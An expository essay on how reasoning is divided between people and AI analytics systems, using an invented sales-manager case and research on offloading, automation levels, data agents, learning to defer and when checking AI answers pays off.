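# Cognitive delegation: how reasoning is divided between people and AI analytics systems

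## What cognitive delegation means

Cognitive delegation means handing steps of a person's reasoning to an automated system. People have long used tools to remember things and to calculate. Software can now also work out why something happened and recommend what to do about it, and companies sell it to people who must make decisions from business data but have no training in analysing it. Researchers don't yet know whether those people then make better or worse decisions, and the question is confusing partly because researchers use "cognitive delegation" to mean different things.

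Suppose a sales manager with no statistical training has to decide whether to cut the price in the western region, where sales fell last quarter. She asks her company's analytics system why sales fell and whether to lower the price. A minute later she has a short text and a chart. According to the text, most of the fall comes from a handful of retail customers, who began to buy less soon after a competitor lowered its price, and a 5 percent cut would probably win them back. That may be right, but it may also be wrong in a way she couldn't detect from the text. Perhaps those customers bought less because they had stocked up the quarter before and still had full warehouses, not because of the price. The case is invented, but ThoughtSpot's documentation page *Why questions in Spotter* gives a similar question, "Why did my sales drop last month?", as a sample of what users can ask.

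### From the dashboard to augmented analytics

An older system would have given the manager a dashboard. Stephen Few, a writer on data display, defined a dashboard in InformationWeek as a single screen that shows the most important information for some objective, so that a person can monitor it at a glance. It would have shown her the western line going down. She would have had to do the rest herself: choose an earlier period to compare with, decide whether to break the figures down by product or by customer, decide which explanations to consider, and work out what a lower price would do to volume and profit. If she could not do this, she could ask an analyst or guess.

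Augmented analytics is business analysis software that takes over part of that job. The research firm Gartner coined the term in 2017, according to Prat's *Augmented Analytics* (2019), and defines it as the use of machine learning and other AI to help prepare data, generate insights and explain them. *Augmented Analytics* places it in a third generation of business intelligence, after the data warehouses of the 1990s and the self-service tools of the following decades, which let business users explore data without going to the IT department. In the late 2010s, users of augmented analytics still had to phrase their questions in a constrained syntax, and the tools could hardly hold a dialogue because they did not keep earlier questions in memory.

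Current products go much further. Databricks' *Agent mode in Genie spaces* describes a system that drafts a research plan with hypotheses, runs several database queries, and revises the plan after each result until it has enough evidence to answer. Such vendor descriptions explain what the products are built to do, but they are not evidence of how often the products' explanations are correct. Prat held that machines may be very good at solving problems but that posing them is inherently human. In the sales case, this still roughly holds for the main question, which the manager typed. It no longer holds for the smaller questions, such as whether the cause is the price, one customer or the season, because a system of this kind generates those itself.

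### What delegation adds to offloading

*Beyond Adoption Intention* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive delegation as the process by which non-technical users rely on AI-generated insights, explanations and recommendations instead of doing the analytical reasoning themselves. The user's main task then changes from analysis to evaluation. For example, when an AI system explains a fall in sales, the manager judges whether the explanation is credible, whether it fits what she knows of the region, and whether to act on it, instead of working out the cause herself. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes the same shift, from producing things to evaluating them, among users of generative AI in general.

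Evaluation is often the lighter task, but this arrangement assigns it to people who are poorly placed to do it. Pham and colleagues chose to study non-technical users precisely because such users cannot independently verify what the system gives them. According to the paper, users who cannot inspect the reasoning delegate it because they trust the system. That seems a fair description, though it leaves open whether the trust is deserved.

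The idea of cognitive delegation descends from cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines offloading as the use of physical action to change the information processing a task requires, in order to reduce mental demand. The paper's examples include tilting the head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Nothing outside the head reaches a conclusion in either case, and the phone only stores a time and rings.

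Pham and colleagues restate this more loosely as the use of external resources to reduce internal cognitive demands, a definition broad enough to include a system that performs the whole analysis. They also draw on research on human-AI teams, which studies people and AI systems working on the same task, for the claim that a system can complement a person's decision by supplying recommendations and explanations. To these ideas they add that the work people delegate is higher-order reasoning, which includes finding the pattern, explaining it and recommending an action. They present this as an extension of existing ideas, not as a new theoretical construct.

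Cognitive delegation may differ in kind from offloading, or it may just be more offloading. Risko seems content with the older term. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short article he co-wrote, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) treat offloading to language models as a matter of form and degree. A student with a mathematics problem might ask the AI only for a suggestion about how to approach it, review a full solution from the AI, or let the AI submit the answer. They count all three as offloading, though they expect the effects on the student to differ.

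In *Offloading?*, the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner argues that this stretches the word too far. He says pencil and paper offload because they hold intermediate results while the person goes on thinking, whereas AI takes over the thinking, which he wants to call outsourcing. His clearest criterion is who selects the operations. A calculator executes the ones a person specifies, but an AI system selects them itself. Kirschner applies this criterion inconsistently, since a little earlier in the essay he gives the calculator as an example of outsourcing, but it is still a good one. It clearly makes the sales case outsourcing, because the system chose the breakdown by customer and the search for competitors' prices, neither of which the manager had specified.

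*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines offloading as handing over a narrow, well-defined subtask while keeping hold of the structure of the problem, and contrasts this with what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. A wide range of cases falls between the two. For example, a manager who lets the system do the entire analysis and then questions it hard has handed over far more than a subtask, but she has not surrendered. A useful concept of delegation has to include cases like hers.

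Much of the research on the adoption of business software rests on the Technology Acceptance Model, which dates from 1989 and predicts whether people intend to use a system from how useful and easy to use they find it. Pham and colleagues do not dispute that it predicts this well, but they object that it comes from a time when analytical systems were passive tools and users did all the reasoning. That assumption does little harm when the system is a dashboard. But when the system itself reasons, a manager can find it useful and easy to use, consult it daily, and still decide badly, either because she accepts whatever it returns or because she habitually discounts it. Measuring her intention to use the system would miss both failures.

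### Delegation as a relation between two parties

Baird and Maruping (2021) raised the passive-tool problem some years earlier in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*. They argue that theories of information system use give primacy to the human and assume the system does nothing until someone uses it. They call a system "agentic" when it can take on responsibility for a task with ambiguous requirements and seek the best outcome under uncertainty. "Why did sales fall in the west?" is such a task, because the question doesn't specify what would count as an explanation or when to stop looking for one.

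The theory replaces the concept of use with delegation. *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (Svensson and Keller, 2024) describes how a delegator transfers rights and responsibilities for a task to a proxy, which accepts them. Each party brings its endowments (its assets and capabilities), its preferences and its role. Delegation also depends on how complex the task is, whether it can be divided into parts, and whether it calls for physical, digital or cognitive action. In these terms, cognitive delegation is the delegation of tasks that call for thought.

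Three mechanisms connect the person and the system, and the manager's example includes all of them: appraisal, distribution and coordination. She first appraises the system by judging, through reasoning or feeling, what it can do compared with what she can do. She then distributes the work. She may transfer the task outright, by typing the question and waiting, or she may attach rules, such as requiring the system to compare the quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. She coordinates by monitoring the work and adjusting the rules, which takes her time and attention. The outcome then influences her next appraisal. Although the system carried out the task, others usually hold the human responsible.

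The theory shows where a non-expert is weak. Her appraisal compares skill in statistics, and she has none, so she can judge by little except how earlier advice turned out. That feedback is also poor. If she cuts the price and sales recover, she cannot tell whether the cut caused the recovery or the retailers had emptied their warehouses.

Baird and Maruping also allow for delegation from system to person. For example, an analytics system that finds two possible causes and cannot distinguish between them with its data might pass the question back to the manager, who knows the customers. Databricks documents a limited version of this, in which its system can ask the user a follow-up question when it cannot generate an answer. There is little evidence for the fuller version. Svensson and Keller interviewed 17 Swedish students who had used ChatGPT, and in some cases GitHub Copilot, for programming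 coursework. Every transfer of responsibility they recorded was from student to system, mostly without negotiation, and the system asked for clarification in only a few instances. The students were using early chatbots for low-stakes assignments, so the result is weak evidence about agents that plan their own work.

### A contested word

Some writers use "cognitive delegation" to name a mistake. In *AI Sprints*, a proposal for short, intensive research sessions with language models in the humanities and social sciences, David Berry (2025) calls it the primary issue to avoid. He uses the term for cases where a researcher offloads interpretive judgment to the model and accepts its framing uncritically. He contrasts this with "productive augmentation", in which the researcher keeps control of the questions, the analytical framework and the interpretation while the model processes material and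 writes code. He describes a third condition, "cognitive overhead", in which managing the model uses up the effort the model was meant to save.

Berry arrived at these categories by building educational software with Google's Gemini. At first he assumed that the model could parse complicated documents because it had managed simpler ones. It produced increasingly elaborate and buggy code without indicating that the whole approach was unworkable, and its positive replies encouraged him to continue. Later he found the faulty part himself and directed the model to a better solution, which it implemented quickly. Overhead began at around a thousand lines of code, when he had to keep reminding the model which version was current.

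Bad code at least fails visibly. In Berry's more worrying example, a researcher asks a model to sort interviews about precarious work into themes and gets back "job insecurity", "financial stress" and "work-life balance". The themes look sensible, but Berry suspects that they may owe more to management literature in the training data than to critical sociology, and that a researcher who accepts them has quietly dropped the questions about power that the study was meant to answer. He calls this the "competence effect", in which fluent, confident output hides a lack of ability. The interview case is hypothetical and the software project is one person's experience, so neither shows how common the problem is. But the same thing can happen to the sales manager. If the system explains the fall by customer, product and competitor price, she has accepted, probably without noticing, that the cause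 lies in the company's data.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define the two terms differently. For them, amplification requires that the person and AI together achieve more than either could alone, while the person's own ability stays intact or improves. Delegation means outsourcing a large part of the cognitive work, often with the result that the AI's contribution dominates and the person gets worse at the task unaided. Di Santi and Florida propose tracking this decline with periodic tests while the AI is off. Berry objects to a lack of scrutiny at the moment of use, whereas they are mainly concerned with how using AI affects the person over time. Either problem can occur without the other, since a manager might question every answer and still lose skill, or accept a single recommendation unchecked and lose none.

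Both definitions describe something real, but if delegation is uncritical by definition, or by definition tends to erode skill, then whether it is bad is settled without evidence. Other authors separate what delegation is from whether it is good. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference that goes beyond what a system has shown it can do. Peine and Abhari (2026), in *Agentic AI and Delegation Paradox*, set out to explain why similar systems have different cognitive outcomes for different users, a question that makes sense only if delegation is not harmful in itself.

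From here on, cognitive delegation is a neutral term for handing reasoning steps to a system and relying on what it returns, whether or not that is wise and whether the person is an expert or a novice. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) distinguishes between execution and governance, which helps describe much of what worries Berry. Execution is carrying out a task's operations. Governance is setting the goal and standards, and deciding when to stop and what to accept. A person can delegate nearly all the execution and keep the governance. A system can also gain influence over how a problem is framed while its share of the operations hardly changes. Berry's interview researcher has given away governance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) supports treating the two separately. People who wanted AI to lead also tended to want more automation, but wanting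 to collaborate with AI was not associated with wanting more or less automation.

### Perceived and measured decision quality

"Better decisions" is also ambiguous. Pham and colleagues define perceived decision quality as the user's own assessment of how timely, well informed and in line with the organisation's goals her decisions are. Measured decision quality compares the decision with a known right answer or with what actually happened. The manager could rate her decision to cut the price by 5 percent highly on all three criteria and still lose money on customers who would have come back anyway.

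It is hard to measure whether the price cut was right, because the company would need to know what western sales would have been without it. The company could estimate this by lowering the price for only some customers, chosen at random. Even then, a sound decision can turn out badly by chance. A task with a known answer avoids these difficulties, but it is more clear-cut than the manager's problem.

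Asking people is much easier, but the answers can mislead. Pham and colleagues found in a survey that users who trusted the system more also rated their own decisions higher, but they caution that trusting users may judge their decisions more kindly. They add that respondents may want to appear competent, and that people with little analytical skill may overrate decisions they copied from the system. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies in which participants adopted AI output with little scrutiny while growing more confident.

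Self-ratings are not always too high, so lowering them all by a fixed amount would not make them accurate measurements. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people diagnostic decisions to make with different amounts of support for memory and for judgment. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. People who offloaded only judgment were overconfident, while those who offloaded both memory and judgment were underconfident.

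## Which parts of an analysis are handed over

The effect of delegation can depend on which parts of a task a person hands over, as Cheatle and Banks found for confidence. The table below splits the invented sales case into eight stages. It assumes that the manager types only her question and reads the text and chart that come back.

| Stage | What the manager supplies | What the system does | What she no longer sees |
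| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing the question | The region, the quarter and the idea of a price cut | Turns "why" into questions a database can answer | That these questions are narrower than hers |
| Choosing data | Permission to read company data | Picks tables, and perhaps searches the web for competitors' prices | The sources it left out, such as the retailers' stock levels |
| Cleaning | Usually nothing | Removes duplicates, fills or drops missing values | How many records changed, and how |
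| Defining the measure | The word "sales" | Picks orders, invoices or shipments, and a period to compare with | Whether sales also fell by the other definitions |
| Modelling | Usually nothing | Splits the fall by customer and product, estimates the response to a lower price | The assumptions behind the estimate |
| Interpreting | Her knowledge of the region, if she thinks to add it | Goes from "bought less after" to "bought less because of" | Explanations it never tested |
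| Recommending | The company's aims, if she states them | Compares some options and proposes a 5 percent cut | The options it passed over |
| Deciding | Her approval | Nothing, unless it can change prices itself | How few options reached her |

In practice, analysts go back and forth between these stages, and a system may merge two of them or skip one. But a mistake at an early stage affects everything after it. According to *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), an error by a general-purpose AI agent usually spoils only the output it appears in, while an error in data work can spread unnoticed to later results.

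Cleaning is a good example. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (Gu, Palani and Setlur, 2026) describes a participant who noticed that ChatGPT had filled the gaps in a survey with average values. This leaves the average unchanged but makes the respondents look more alike than they are. The participant told ChatGPT to remove the values and, when summarising the analysis more than a week later, still advised readers to double-check the file. People in this study had an average of 11 years of experience with data, whereas the sales manager probably wouldn't have asked what happened to the gaps.

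Her recommendation also depends on numbers that she may never see. If the price falls by 5 percent, volume has to grow by about 5.3 percent to keep revenue the same, because 1 ÷ 0.95 is about 1.053. Keeping profit the same takes much more growth. If the company earns 20 cents on each dollar of sales, the cut takes 5 of those cents, so the company has to sell a third more (20 ÷ 15). The phrase "would probably win them back" relies on an estimate of how strongly customers respond to price, and perhaps on an unstated choice to aim for revenue over profit. Someone doing the calculation by hand would have had to choose both the estimate and the aim.

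### From a question to a written answer

VentureBeat reports that a finance analyst at OpenAI once needed hours to compare revenue across regions and customer groups, because it meant searching through 70,000 datasets, checking how the tables were structured and writing queries. Now the analyst types the question into Slack and gets a chart in minutes. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes in useful detail how the system does this. Xu, Suresh and Tang work for OpenAI, so their praise for the system's quality deserves some skepticism.

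Most of the preparation happens before anyone asks a question. Once a day, a program collects what the company knows about its tables: how people have used them, what staff have written about them, and what an AI coding model can infer from the code that produces them. It converts these descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the descriptions closest to it in meaning and passes them to a language model. The model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it, and uses the result to choose what to run next. If a query returns no rows, the model checks for a faulty filter or link between tables and tries again. At the end, it reports its findings, summarizes its assumptions and steps, and links to the underlying results.

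In one sample question, about New York taxi trips, the user asked which pairs of postal districts were the most unreliable, with the largest gap between "typical and worst-case travel times". The system measured the gap between the median trip time and the 95th percentile, which only one trip in twenty exceeds. The 99th percentile would also have been a sensible choice and might have ranked other pairs first. When a question is vague, the system asks for clarification, and if the user doesn't reply, it uses a default. For a question about business growth with no dates, this may be the last seven or 30 days. Users can also save a correction for the whole company, so the definition behind one person's answer may come from a colleague's earlier conversation.

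Xu and colleagues say that this design moves iteration from the user to the agent. This saves a lot of time, but people also learn about their data from failed attempts. An analyst who gets different user counts from two similar tables may discover that one of them includes people who never logged in. A user who receives only the final count doesn't learn that the tables differ.

Some errors produce no error message. If a query links each order to several delivery records, for example, it can count the same order several times and make the total too high. An empty result prompts another attempt, but a total that is 10 percent too high looks like any other total. The system can also catch errors that a person would miss. When a user asked why use of a product feature had dipped in December, the system traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun on November 13, 2025. The fault had left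 some usage uncounted, so usage had not fallen as the figures suggested. The system could work this out because it can read internal documents as well as tables. A system with access only to the tables might have attributed the dip to customer behavior.

OpenAI tests the agent with questions for which a person has written the correct query, and compares the data that query returns with the data from the agent's query. This is a good check on the choice of tables, the filters and the definition of the measure, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is true or a recommendation is wise. The sales manager asked for both an explanation and a recommendation.

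### What the conversations look like

Gu and colleagues recorded the same kind of work from the user's side. They recruited ten data workers through mailing lists at an analytics software company and gave them data from a survey of 4,042 coffee drinkers, with 57 columns, some mostly empty. The participants had to plan a coffee shop using ChatGPT's data analysis tool. The researchers had designed the task to take about 45 minutes, but participants spent an average of 69 minutes on it.

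The conversations averaged 29.5 turns, where a turn is one request and the reply to it, compared with about two and a half in WildChat, a large collection of everyday chatbot conversations. The participants' requests averaged 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the replies averaged 320, excluding code, tables and charts. About 22 turns in each conversation involved code, and each conversation produced about 16 different charts. By volume, then, the system did nearly all of the writing and all of the computing.

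The participants still directed the analysis. Their most common requests included specific charts, changes to the data, and refinements of earlier requests. One participant began with an overview of the survey and then turned to which coffee to buy. That led to a chart of preferences by age, which took several turns to get right, and then to comparisons by gender, urban or rural location, and political affiliation. Participants chose each step after looking at the previous result, whereas the sales manager made one request and her system chose the remaining steps.

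Gu and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that people who no longer write the code are less engaged in analytical decisions and less likely to maintain a clear understanding of the analysis. Their own study cannot confirm this because all ten participants used ChatGPT. All of them had to reorient themselves when they returned to their conversations after a week or more, though people also forget analyses they have done by hand. One participant recognised that some data had been cleaned but needed more detail to remember what the cleaning involved.

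### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers had to divide thinking between people and machines long before language models, mainly in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the functions that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, one machine might flag an abnormal reading, another might combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, software might recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump might deliver it.

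Each stage can be automated to a different level, fairly independently of the others. For example, a doctor can leave the whole diagnosis to software and still choose the treatment without help. When the stage is choosing an action, a machine at a low level of automation offers a set of options. At a higher level, it picks one and carries it out unless the person objects, and at the highest level it acts alone.

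In the sales case, picking the tables belongs to the first stage, and everything from cleaning the data to interpreting the results belongs to the second. Proposing the price cut takes the system only partway into the third stage, since the manager can refuse. Framing the question has no obvious place in the scheme. Unlike a pilot, who usually knows what the task is, the manager has to work out what she is asking.

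Whether automation only analyses information or also helps choose an action seems to matter a great deal to how well people perform. Across 18 experiments, most of them with students as operators, people performed better with more automation as long as it worked. The average rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance. When the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more of it tended to do worse (−0.34). Six of the experiments compared help with analysis against help with choosing an action, and in these both correlations were stronger, at 0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. One possible explanation is that people who choose their own actions stay familiar with the situation and can take over when they have to.

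The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments supplied data on breakdowns, and the same three researchers ran both. The calculation also used only rankings, so it measures how consistently performance fell but not by how much.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to business analytics. A complete breakdown is obvious, and a manager whose system is down can wait or ask an analyst. A wrong recommendation is more dangerous to her because it can look just like a right one. The closest measure in the 18 experiments combined errors of this kind, such as following bad advice, with direct tests of how well people understood the situation. Of the 11 experiments with such data, five found that people understood the situation less well as automation increased, four found no effect and two found the opposite. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which tests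 an aid for avoiding collisions at sea, also reports that most earlier research on what makes people depend on decision aids used aids that only diagnose. There is therefore less evidence about systems that recommend than about systems that explain.

Database researchers have proposed a simpler scale, modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Luo et al., 2025) ranks data agents, which are language-model systems that manage, prepare or analyse data, from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system invents new methods and needs no human involvement. At level 1 the system suggests a query and a person runs it. At level 2 the system runs queries itself, within a procedure that a person has designed. At level 3 the system also designs the procedure, and a person reviews its plans and results. At level 4 nobody reviews the work, and the system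 looks for problems without waiting for a question.

The sales manager is using something close to level 3. In early 2026 Luo and colleagues described research systems as only partly reaching that level, since they typically worked in constrained environments with curated tools and data. Her difficulty is that level 3 assumes a supervisor who can review the plan, and she can't tell a good way of linking two tables from a bad one. If she approves whatever comes back, she is in practice using the system at level 4, though its makers may have designed it for level 3.

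### Execution and governance

A scale from 0 to 5 also puts doing the work (execution) and directing it (governance) on a single measure, as if they changed together. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* separates the two. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but the sales case shows how one can change without the other.

Suppose the manager asks for three tables showing western sales by customer, by product and by month, each compared with the same quarter a year earlier. The system writes and runs three queries, and she interprets the results. Suppose instead that she asks why sales fell, and the system runs the same queries and returns the same tables under the heading "Where competitors are undercutting us". The system performs the same operations in both cases, but in the second it also defines the problem as one of price competition. She is then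 likely to spend the afternoon deciding how far to cut the price, and may never ask whether the retailers' warehouses are full.

A system can direct an analysis while doing even less than this. It might only suggest that she compare her prices with those of two competitors and treat a gap of more than 3 percent as a reason to act. Even if she then collected every price and built the spreadsheet herself, the system would have supplied the hypothesis, the standard of evidence and the decision rule. Stopping rules can also direct an analysis. Databricks' agent ends its research when it has enough evidence, so whatever counts as "enough" determines which explanations it never reaches.

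The manager could keep the governance and hand over the execution by telling the system to leave out customers who joined this year, to test the warehouse explanation before the price explanation, and to recommend nothing. She needs no SQL for this, but she does need to know that these choices exist. There may also be a limit to how closely anyone should direct the steps. Xu and colleagues found that highly prescriptive instructions made their agent's results worse, because questions that look alike differ in their details and rigid rules often led it to take the wrong approach. They got better results when they described the goal and let the model choose how to reach it. These were the developers' standing instructions, not a user's requests, but the findings suggest that a user can keep control of goals and standards more easily than control of every step.

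Governance is hard to see in a log of clicks. A user who reads an answer and passes it on may have checked it against her own criteria or adopted the system's, and the record looks the same either way. Who governed is also unclear when a manager considers the system's framing and agrees with it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* proposes a test of whether such distinctions are worth making. Measures of who does what and who directs it should predict something that the amount of AI use doesn't, such as how well people later work alone. If they don't, that part of the framework loses support.

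### Partial delegation

Most people don't want to hand over everything when they can choose how much to delegate. *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) asked 272 participants how much they would delegate in 23 everyday scenarios, and partial delegation was the most common choice. The study was exploratory and covered mundane tasks, so it provides little direct evidence about business analysis.

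An older survey, Lubars and Tan's *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (2019), had similar results. It collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to medical diagnosis. Respondents could choose no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, or full automation. The most popular choice was a person leading with AI help, and no task's average rating amounted to a preference for full automation. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability and in its alignment with the respondent's interests. However, each version of the survey had only about five responses per task, and people agreed little about the same task. They were also judging AI as it seemed in 2019.

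"Partial" can mean quite different things. Lubars and Tan define "AI leads" as the AI performing the task and asking the person for suggestions or confirmation when appropriate, which describes the sales manager's case best of the four options. She might well say that she leads and the AI assists, though, because she asked the question and will make the decision. People who say they want to stay in the lead may be thinking of the final decision, or of all the choices that come before it.

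The data workers in Gu and colleagues' study left the code to ChatGPT, but nine of the ten wanted to stay involved in writing the summaries of their findings. One wanted "tight control" over the final wording. Several added background missing from the conversations, such as which questions their stakeholders had been asking and why the analysis mattered.

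## When handing over a task improves the result

The data workers who kept control of their summaries were probably right to do so, because they had information that ChatGPT lacked. In general, each case should go to whichever party is more likely to get it right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that this rule minimizes the combined errors of a program and an expert on tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as detecting pneumonia on an X-ray.

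This version of the rule counts only errors, but a person's time also costs money. Suppose a wrong answer costs the sales manager's company $500, and on one question the AI has a 40 percent chance of being right and she has a 70 percent chance. The expected cost of error is $300 if the AI answers and $150 if she does. She should answer the question herself unless her time and the delay together cost more than the $150 difference. On a question where the AI has a 90 percent chance of being right and she has an 80 percent chance, the AI should answer even if her time costs nothing.

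Delay can affect other people's questions too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which a language model can send queries to a group of experts with limited time. Each query it sends may lengthen the wait for later ones. The best policy is to send a query only if the expected harm from a wrong answer outweighs the combined burden of the review and the extra congestion. An answer worth reviewing when the experts are idle may therefore not be worth reviewing when they have a backlog. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right, whereas the manager can be wrong.

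### Sorting 100 questions

Suppose the manager's company has 100 questions about its sales. Eighty are routine, and 20 depend on local facts missing from the data, such as whether the retailers' warehouses are full.

| Kind of question | Number | AI is right | Manager is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 80 | 90% | 80% |
| Turns on local facts | 20 | 40% | 70% |

The AI alone gets 80 questions right (72 routine and 8 others), and the manager alone gets 78 (64 routine and 14 others). If the AI takes all the routine questions and the manager takes the rest, they get 72 + 14 = 86. This is an example of complementarity, where each party is better on different cases, so a good split could beat either party alone. Many papers also use the word for a combination that actually beats both, but "synergy" is a clearer name for that result.

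Someone who compared only the averages, 80 and 78, would hand over everything and lose six right answers. Two systems with similar averages can differ much more than this on particular tasks. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI models on work for regulated firms, reports that two openly available models scored 0.927 and 0.954 across all its tasks, but 0.319 and 0.917 on reconciling financial statements.

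The manager will probably not sort the questions perfectly. If she sends each one to the better party with probability *s*, the expected score is

80 × (0.8 + 0.1*s*) + 20 × (0.4 + 0.3*s*) = 72 + 14*s*.

Splitting the work beats the AI's 80 only if *s* exceeds 8/14, or about 57 percent. Sorting by coin flip gives 79, so a careless split is worse than leaving all the work to the AI.

The 57 percent threshold applies when she sorts both kinds of question equally well. If she sends everything to the AI, she sorts 80 of the 100 questions correctly but scores 80, whereas the formula gives 83.2. Keeping a routine question lowers the expected score by 0.1, while handing over an unusual one lowers it by 0.3. She therefore scores higher than the AI alone as long as she keeps fewer than three routine questions for every unusual one. When she is unsure which kind a question is, she should often keep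 it.

Dividing a task between a person and an algorithm can improve the result more when their strengths differ more. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give three invented medical scenarios in which the average loss, a measure of error, is always 0.75 for the unaided doctor and 0.50 for the algorithm. When the doctor relies mostly on the weaker party for each type of case, the combination has a loss of 0.79, worse than either alone. Putting three quarters of the weight on the stronger party lowers the loss to 0.53, still worse than the algorithm alone. With the same weights but larger differences between the parties' strengths, the loss falls to 0.45 and the combination beats both. To beat the algorithm, the doctor would need to put more than 81 percent of the weight on the stronger party when the differences are small, but only about 68 percent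 when they are large.

A person can choose which cases to hand over only by differences she can see. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model someone who has to treat cases the same way if they look alike to her. If the manager can't tell which questions depend on local facts, all 100 look alike, and her best choice is to hand over all of them.

The most accurate AI is not always the best one to delegate to. Suppose developers could retrain the AI to be right on 92 percent of the routine questions but only 20 percent of the unusual ones. Its own score would fall from 80 to 77.6 percent. However, the score of a team in which the manager keeps the unusual questions would rise from 86 to 87.6 percent, because the AI's answers to those questions no longer matter. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best AI to delegate to is computationally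 hard in general. Developers have to consider which tasks people will hand over, and that depends in turn on what the AI is good at.

### When the AI improves

If the AI's accuracy on the unusual questions rose from 40 to 75 percent, perhaps because it was given the retailers' stock levels, it would score 87 on its own. The manager would still be right on 70 percent of those questions, but each one she kept would lower the expected score, so the best split would give the AI all 100. If she could pick out a smaller group on which she still did better than the AI, such as questions about one retailer she knows well, splitting the questions would raise the expected score again.

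She might also combine her knowledge with the AI's answer instead of choosing who answers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who combined the two perfectly would always gain from the AI and would never do worse than the AI alone, however good it became. But people often count the same evidence twice. For example, the manager might read in a sales report that a competitor has cut its price, then treat an AI's agreement as independent confirmation even though the AI used the same report.

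In this model, the result depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If she has less than half of it, even a weak AI helps her. With an overlap of about two thirds, and the paper's sample values for the other quantities, the AI helps only if its information is at least 0.68 times as precise as hers. Above 1.10 times, she would do better to leave the decision to the AI. This range is narrow if the AI keeps improving. Both limits assume that she ignores the overlap completely, so a person who learned to allow for it would stay useful for longer.

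### When an answer is worth checking

The manager can also let the AI answer, check the answer, and redo the work if she finds an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a condition for this to be worthwhile:

AI's error rate × share of errors the check catches × net value of a redo > cost of the check.

The net value of a redo is the person's chance of getting it right, times the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, minus the cost of the redo.

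Suppose a check costs $20 of the manager's time and catches half of the AI's errors, and doing or redoing a question costs $50. The AI has its original accuracy, and a wrong answer still costs $500. On the unusual questions, redoing a wrong answer is worth 0.7 × $500 − $50 = $300, so a check is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × $300 = $90, more than its $20 cost. On the routine questions, redoing a wrong answer is worth $350, but the AI is wrong only a tenth of the time, so a check is worth $17.50, less than its cost. She should check the unusual answers and accept the routine ones.

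Even so, she would do better to answer the unusual questions herself. Counting errors and time, an unusual question costs $300 on average if she accepts the AI's answer unchecked, $230 if she checks it and $200 if she answers it herself. Checking makes most sense when doing the work costs much more than checking the AI's answer, which is often why people buy analytics software.

The condition is harder for a non-expert to meet. If the manager catches only one error in ten, checking an unusual answer is worth $18, less than the $20 it costs, so it is rational for her to skip the check, though a better checker in the same job should make it. Her incentives may also differ from the company's. If she catches half the errors, the check is worth $90 to the company, but only $6 to her if a wrong answer costs her personally $100. Huang and colleagues use this gap to explain how AI can make a worker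 less valuable to an employer even when the worker is neither biased nor lazy. In their model, a small difference in checking skill can also move a worker abruptly from doing the work by hand to delegating all of it.

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the checker rejects a right answer and replaces it with a wrong one. These would matter most on routine questions, where nearly all the answers she checks are right.

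Huang and colleagues show how to estimate the quantities using records from one clinician who read chest X-rays in 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts' findings on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 percent, and the clinician with the AI did so in 39.5 percent, in about a third less time. According to the model, the clinician spent most of that time checking but caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. This estimate is shaky because 39.5 and 36.8 percent differ by a single case, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of their theory.

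A reviewer can save time by starting with the answers in which the system has the least confidence. *The Checking Problem* argues that the share of output a person must still inspect matters more to a business than accuracy does. It adds that the reviewer has nothing to sort the answers by if the tool gives no confidence level.

### Learning to defer

The system can also decide which cases go to the person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced "learning to defer", in which developers train a model either to answer a case or to pass it to a person. Earlier models could also decline to answer, but they did so whenever they were unsure, regardless of how reliable the person was on that case. Madras and colleagues point out that passing is useful only if the person does better. In their example, if a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the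 doctor is even worse, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They prove that the older method is a special case of theirs, in which the person is equally reliable on every case.

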